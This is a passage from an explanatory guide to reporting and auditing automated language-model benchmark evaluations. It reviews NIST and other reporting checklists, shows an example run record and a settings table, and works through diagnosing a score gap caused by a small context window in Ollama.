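The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and divides them into three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) refers to items in the draft on agent scaffolding, stopping conditions, and budgets for tokens, time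 and cost.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. It tells evaluators to score all models by the same criteria but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Evaluators who refine their protocol between runs should document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results, so that readers can tell whether a result came from the first attempt or a later one.

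*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), also recommends reporting the evaluator's relationship with the developer and confidence intervals for almost every result. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

The table compares this Canadian guidance with three other lists. "Implied" means a broader item, such as "decoding parameters", covers the field, and a dash means the list doesn't name it.

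| Field | Reuel and colleagues' minimum | ISED | Pape and colleagues, self-hosted | Verma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Yes | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Output limit | Yes | – | Implied | Yes |
| Prompts or chat template | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engine and version | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Precision | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Context window | – | – | – | Yes |
| Truncation rate | – | – | – | Yes |
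| Uncertainty | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Per-question scores | – | – | Yes | Yes |

All four lists include temperature, although it changed average scores by about a point or less in the tests described earlier. Only Verma's list includes the context window and the truncation rate, which can reveal much larger losses. Even that list has only one entry for the window, while a run on Ollama needs both the requested and the allocated size, because the server may allocate less than requested.

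A shared file format makes such records easier to compare. The EvalEval Coalition launched one called Every Eval Ever in February 2026 and describes it in *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. An evaluator can post a score to the model's Hugging Face page with a link to the full record. According to Reuel and colleagues, the format's generation fields include temperature, top-p, output limit, prompt template and reasoning.

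Evaluators can record other settings, such as the requested and allocated windows, in the format's `additional_details` slots. Drupal, an open-source web publishing project, uses these slots for its own metadata. Routers are harder to record. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a reviewer of version 0.2.2 asked how to submit results that involve them, and the reply was that support for several models in one workflow would wait until the format becomes more modular.

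### An example run record

The record below continues the earlier maths example, in which prompts have up to 1,200 tokens and answers up to 12,000. The model, hashes and results are invented.

| Field | Value | Reason to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 71.4% (1,428 of 2,000 answers), standard error 1.8 points | Lets a reader judge whether a gap could be chance |
| Benchmark | 500 questions, dataset revision `c81d02f` | A later revision may contain different questions |
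| Weights file | `example-8b-q8_0.gguf`, SHA-256 hash starting `9c41e7d0` | The hash identifies the file even if another has the same name |
| Precision | Weights at 8 bits, KV cache at 16 bits | The score belongs to this compressed copy |
| Engine | Ollama 0.40.16, its own API | Defaults change between versions |
| Hardware | One 16 GB graphics card, one request at a time | Both can affect memory use and rounding |
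| Window requested | 16,384 tokens, in the Modelfile | Shows what the evaluator intended |
| Window allocated | 16,384 tokens, from `ollama ps` | The server may allocate less |
| Longest prompt | 1,200 tokens, by the tokenizer and by the server's count | Matching counts show that the whole prompt arrived |
| Output limit | 12,000 tokens | Sets the longest possible answer |
| Answer length | Median 3,100 tokens, 99th percentile 10,400 | Shows how close normal answers come to the limit |
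| Truncation rate | 0.45% (9 of 2,000) | Bounds the gain from a higher limit |
| Sampling values sent | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, repetition penalty 1.0, presence and frequency penalties 0 | These override the server's defaults |
| Sampling values inherited | Top-k 20 and min-p 0, from the Modelfile | These could differ in another copy of the model |
| Chat template | From the weights file, hash starting `52ab90f3`, thinking on | Determines the exact text the model reads |
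| Tool parser | None, because the benchmark has no tools | A blank could mean that the evaluator forgot it |
| Scorer | Number after "ANSWER:", version 2 | Another rule could mark the same answers differently |
| Runs | 4, with seeds 1 to 4 | More runs reduce sampling noise |
| Errors | 3 timeouts, all answered on retry | Separates server failures from wrong answers |
| Date | 3 to 4 December 2026 | Shows which known bugs could have affected the run |

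A reader can check much of this without running anything. The longest prompt and the output limit total 13,200 tokens, which fits in the context window. Only nine answers reached the output limit, so raising it could add at most 0.45 points to the score.

The evaluator should store the raw answers and per-question scores with the record. Together, these let someone else repeat the run and expect a similar score. To reproduce the same text token by token, Verma lists further requirements, including the order and batching of requests, the cache state and an image of the software environment.

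### Marking values that the evaluator didn't choose

A comparison of several models needs a shorter format. Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAST-Bench*, tested whether AI agents improve by reusing what they saved in earlier sessions. Their settings table uses an asterisk for a provider's documented default and a dash for a setting that they didn't send and for which they found no documented default. Values without an asterisk were in the request. These are four of its seven rows:

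| Model and service | Reasoning | Temperature | Top-p | Output limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI | Medium | 1.0* | 1.0* | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenRouter | On, medium | 0 | 1.0* | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Anthropic-compatible API | On*, high* | 0 | – | 16,384 |
| Kimi K2.6, OpenAI-compatible API | On* | 0 | 0.95* | 16,384 |

A reader can see that GPT-5.4 ran at a different temperature from the others, that DeepSeek ran at a higher effort level than GPT-5.4, and that two output limits are unknown. These details matter for ranking the models, but less for the paper's main measure, which compares each model's performance with and without its saved experience.

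The settings table can't show whether a service applied the values it received. Claude Opus 4.6 ran through OpenRouter, which ignored its own effort field for that model until 22 June 2026. The table has no dates, so if the request used that field, a reader can't tell whether Claude ran at medium effort. Adding columns for the date and the context window would help.

Xue and colleagues also report their time limits and failure rules. The agent they used to compare models had 300 seconds per task, and a task that timed out scored zero without a rerun. Kimi K2.6 took 258 seconds on average, which the researchers attribute to slow API responses. Some of its zeros may therefore be due to the API's speed.

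### Auditing someone else's comparison

A reader can often narrow down the possible faults from a table of scores and a short description of the method.

1. **Check who ran each score.** IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 points. In one case, the cause of conflicting MMLU scores for the same LLaMA model was a difference in harnesses. If the two scores in a comparison come from different harnesses, the reader should first look for results from a single one.

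2. **List the missing settings, starting with those that could do the most damage.** For long prompts, these are the context window and the longest prompt. For reasoning models, they are the output limit, truncation rate and effort level. The chat template, tool parser, host and repetition penalty come next, followed by precision and temperature. If the report names the engine version and hardware, the reader can often look up the defaults.

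3. **Match the symptoms to a fault.** The table below gives the most common matches. If run records exist for both a good and a bad run, comparing them field by field is quicker, although Verma warns that a difference is only where the investigation starts.

4. **Choose one rerun.** It should change a single setting, and the competing explanations should predict clearly different results.

| Symptom | First suspect | Rerun or check that would settle it |
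|---|---|---|
| Good scores on short prompts, near guessing on long ones | Context window | Same long questions with a larger window |
| Empty answers, or many of exactly the same length | Output limit | Unfinished questions with twice the limit |
| No tool calls at all | Refused requests or wrong parser | One simple tool call, reading the raw response |
| Multiple-choice score below guessing | Scoring rule or chat template | Re-score the saved answers, with no new run |
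| Correct working, but numbers change when copied | Repetition penalty | Same questions with the penalty at 1.0 |
| The same passage repeated until the limit | Greedy decoding | Same questions at the recommended temperature |
| Same score at every effort level | Ignored effort setting | A few questions at the lowest and highest levels, comparing reasoning tokens |
| Score changes from day to day | Router or host | Same questions on one named host |

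### A gap of 31% to 78%

Suppose a blog post compares two models on 400 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Every prompt contains a document, and some of the documents are very long. A local open-weight model scores 31% and a proprietary API model scores 78%. The post says the local model ran in Ollama on a 16 GB graphics card at temperature 0, and concludes that this model can't understand long documents.

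The same harness produced both scores, but the post omits the context window, longest prompt, output limit, truncation rate, Ollama version and precision. With long documents, the context window is the first setting to suspect, because recent versions of Ollama default to only 4,096 tokens on a 16 GB card.

The author has published the results for each question, so the reader can separate the prompts that fit in that window from those that don't:

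| Questions | Local model | API model |
|---|---|---|
| 48 that fit in 4,096 tokens | 36 right (75%) | 38 right (79%) |
| 352 that don't | 88 right (25%) | 274 right (78%) |
| All 400 | 124 right (31%) | 312 right (78%) |

The models score similarly on short documents, but the local model does no better than guessing on long ones. A low output limit is an unlikely cause, because it would have cut answers off before they gave a letter, leaving the score on those questions nearer zero than 25%. But a model that received every document in full and couldn't use the long ones might produce the same pattern.

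The reader can distinguish these explanations with one rerun. If the longest prompt is 27,000 tokens, the rerun uses the same weights and a 32,768-token window, with no other changes. A random sample of 40 long questions is enough, because a model that guesses should get about 10 right, and one that handles long documents as well as short ones should get about 30. The result is informative about the larger window only if the server's prompt-token counts match the tokenizer's.

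| Right answers out of 40 | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| About 30 | The small window caused nearly all of the gap |
| About 20 | The window caused part of it, and long documents are still harder for this model |
| About 10 | The window wasn't the main cause, so the model is weak on long documents or another fault remains |

If the local model gets about 30 right, the next step is to run the full benchmark at the larger window. If it then scored 75%, it would trail by 3 points, about one standard error of the difference between two separate samples of 400 questions. A paired test could show whether that gap is real.

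A reader who can't run the model can ask the author for the largest prompt-token count that Ollama returned. If that count is no more than 4,096 and the documents run to 27,000 tokens, most of the text never reached the model. Until someone answers that question, the post shows only that the model scored 31% in this installation and doesn't support the claim about long documents.

### When the proprietary model changes or disappears

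The reader in this example can check the 31% by downloading the weights and rerunning the benchmark, but the API model's 78% is harder to check. If a rerun a few months later gives 72%, an outsider usually can't tell how much of the drop comes from new weights, different server software or a new safety filter.

After a developer withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can rerun it, give it new questions, try a higher effort level or check whether an old output limit was too low. A local run can also become hard to repeat when old software no longer works on new hardware, but the weights remain available.

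What an evaluator saved during the original run determines which questions others can still answer:

| Saved material | What it still allows |
|---|---|
| Exact requests | Running the same prompts on a newer model |
| Raw answers, stop reasons and token counts | Scoring by a different rule, and measuring truncation and refusals |
| Per-question scores | A paired test against any model with results on the same questions, and a corrected average if some questions prove faulty |
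| Final percentage only | A rough comparison with other percentages |

Raw answers are especially valuable because a scoring error can change results as much as a difference between models does, as Verma's test of three scoring rules showed. Anyone with the saved text could correct such an error, even after the model is no longer available. But saved text can't repair a bad setting, so if the output limit cut off a third of the answers, their endings are lost.

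Publishing everything can conflict with keeping test questions out of future training data. ISED recommends withholding part of each benchmark for this reason, and suggests that the risk falls substantially only if the withheld part is large. An evaluator can still publish each question's score under an ID number without revealing the question, which lets outsiders run paired tests.
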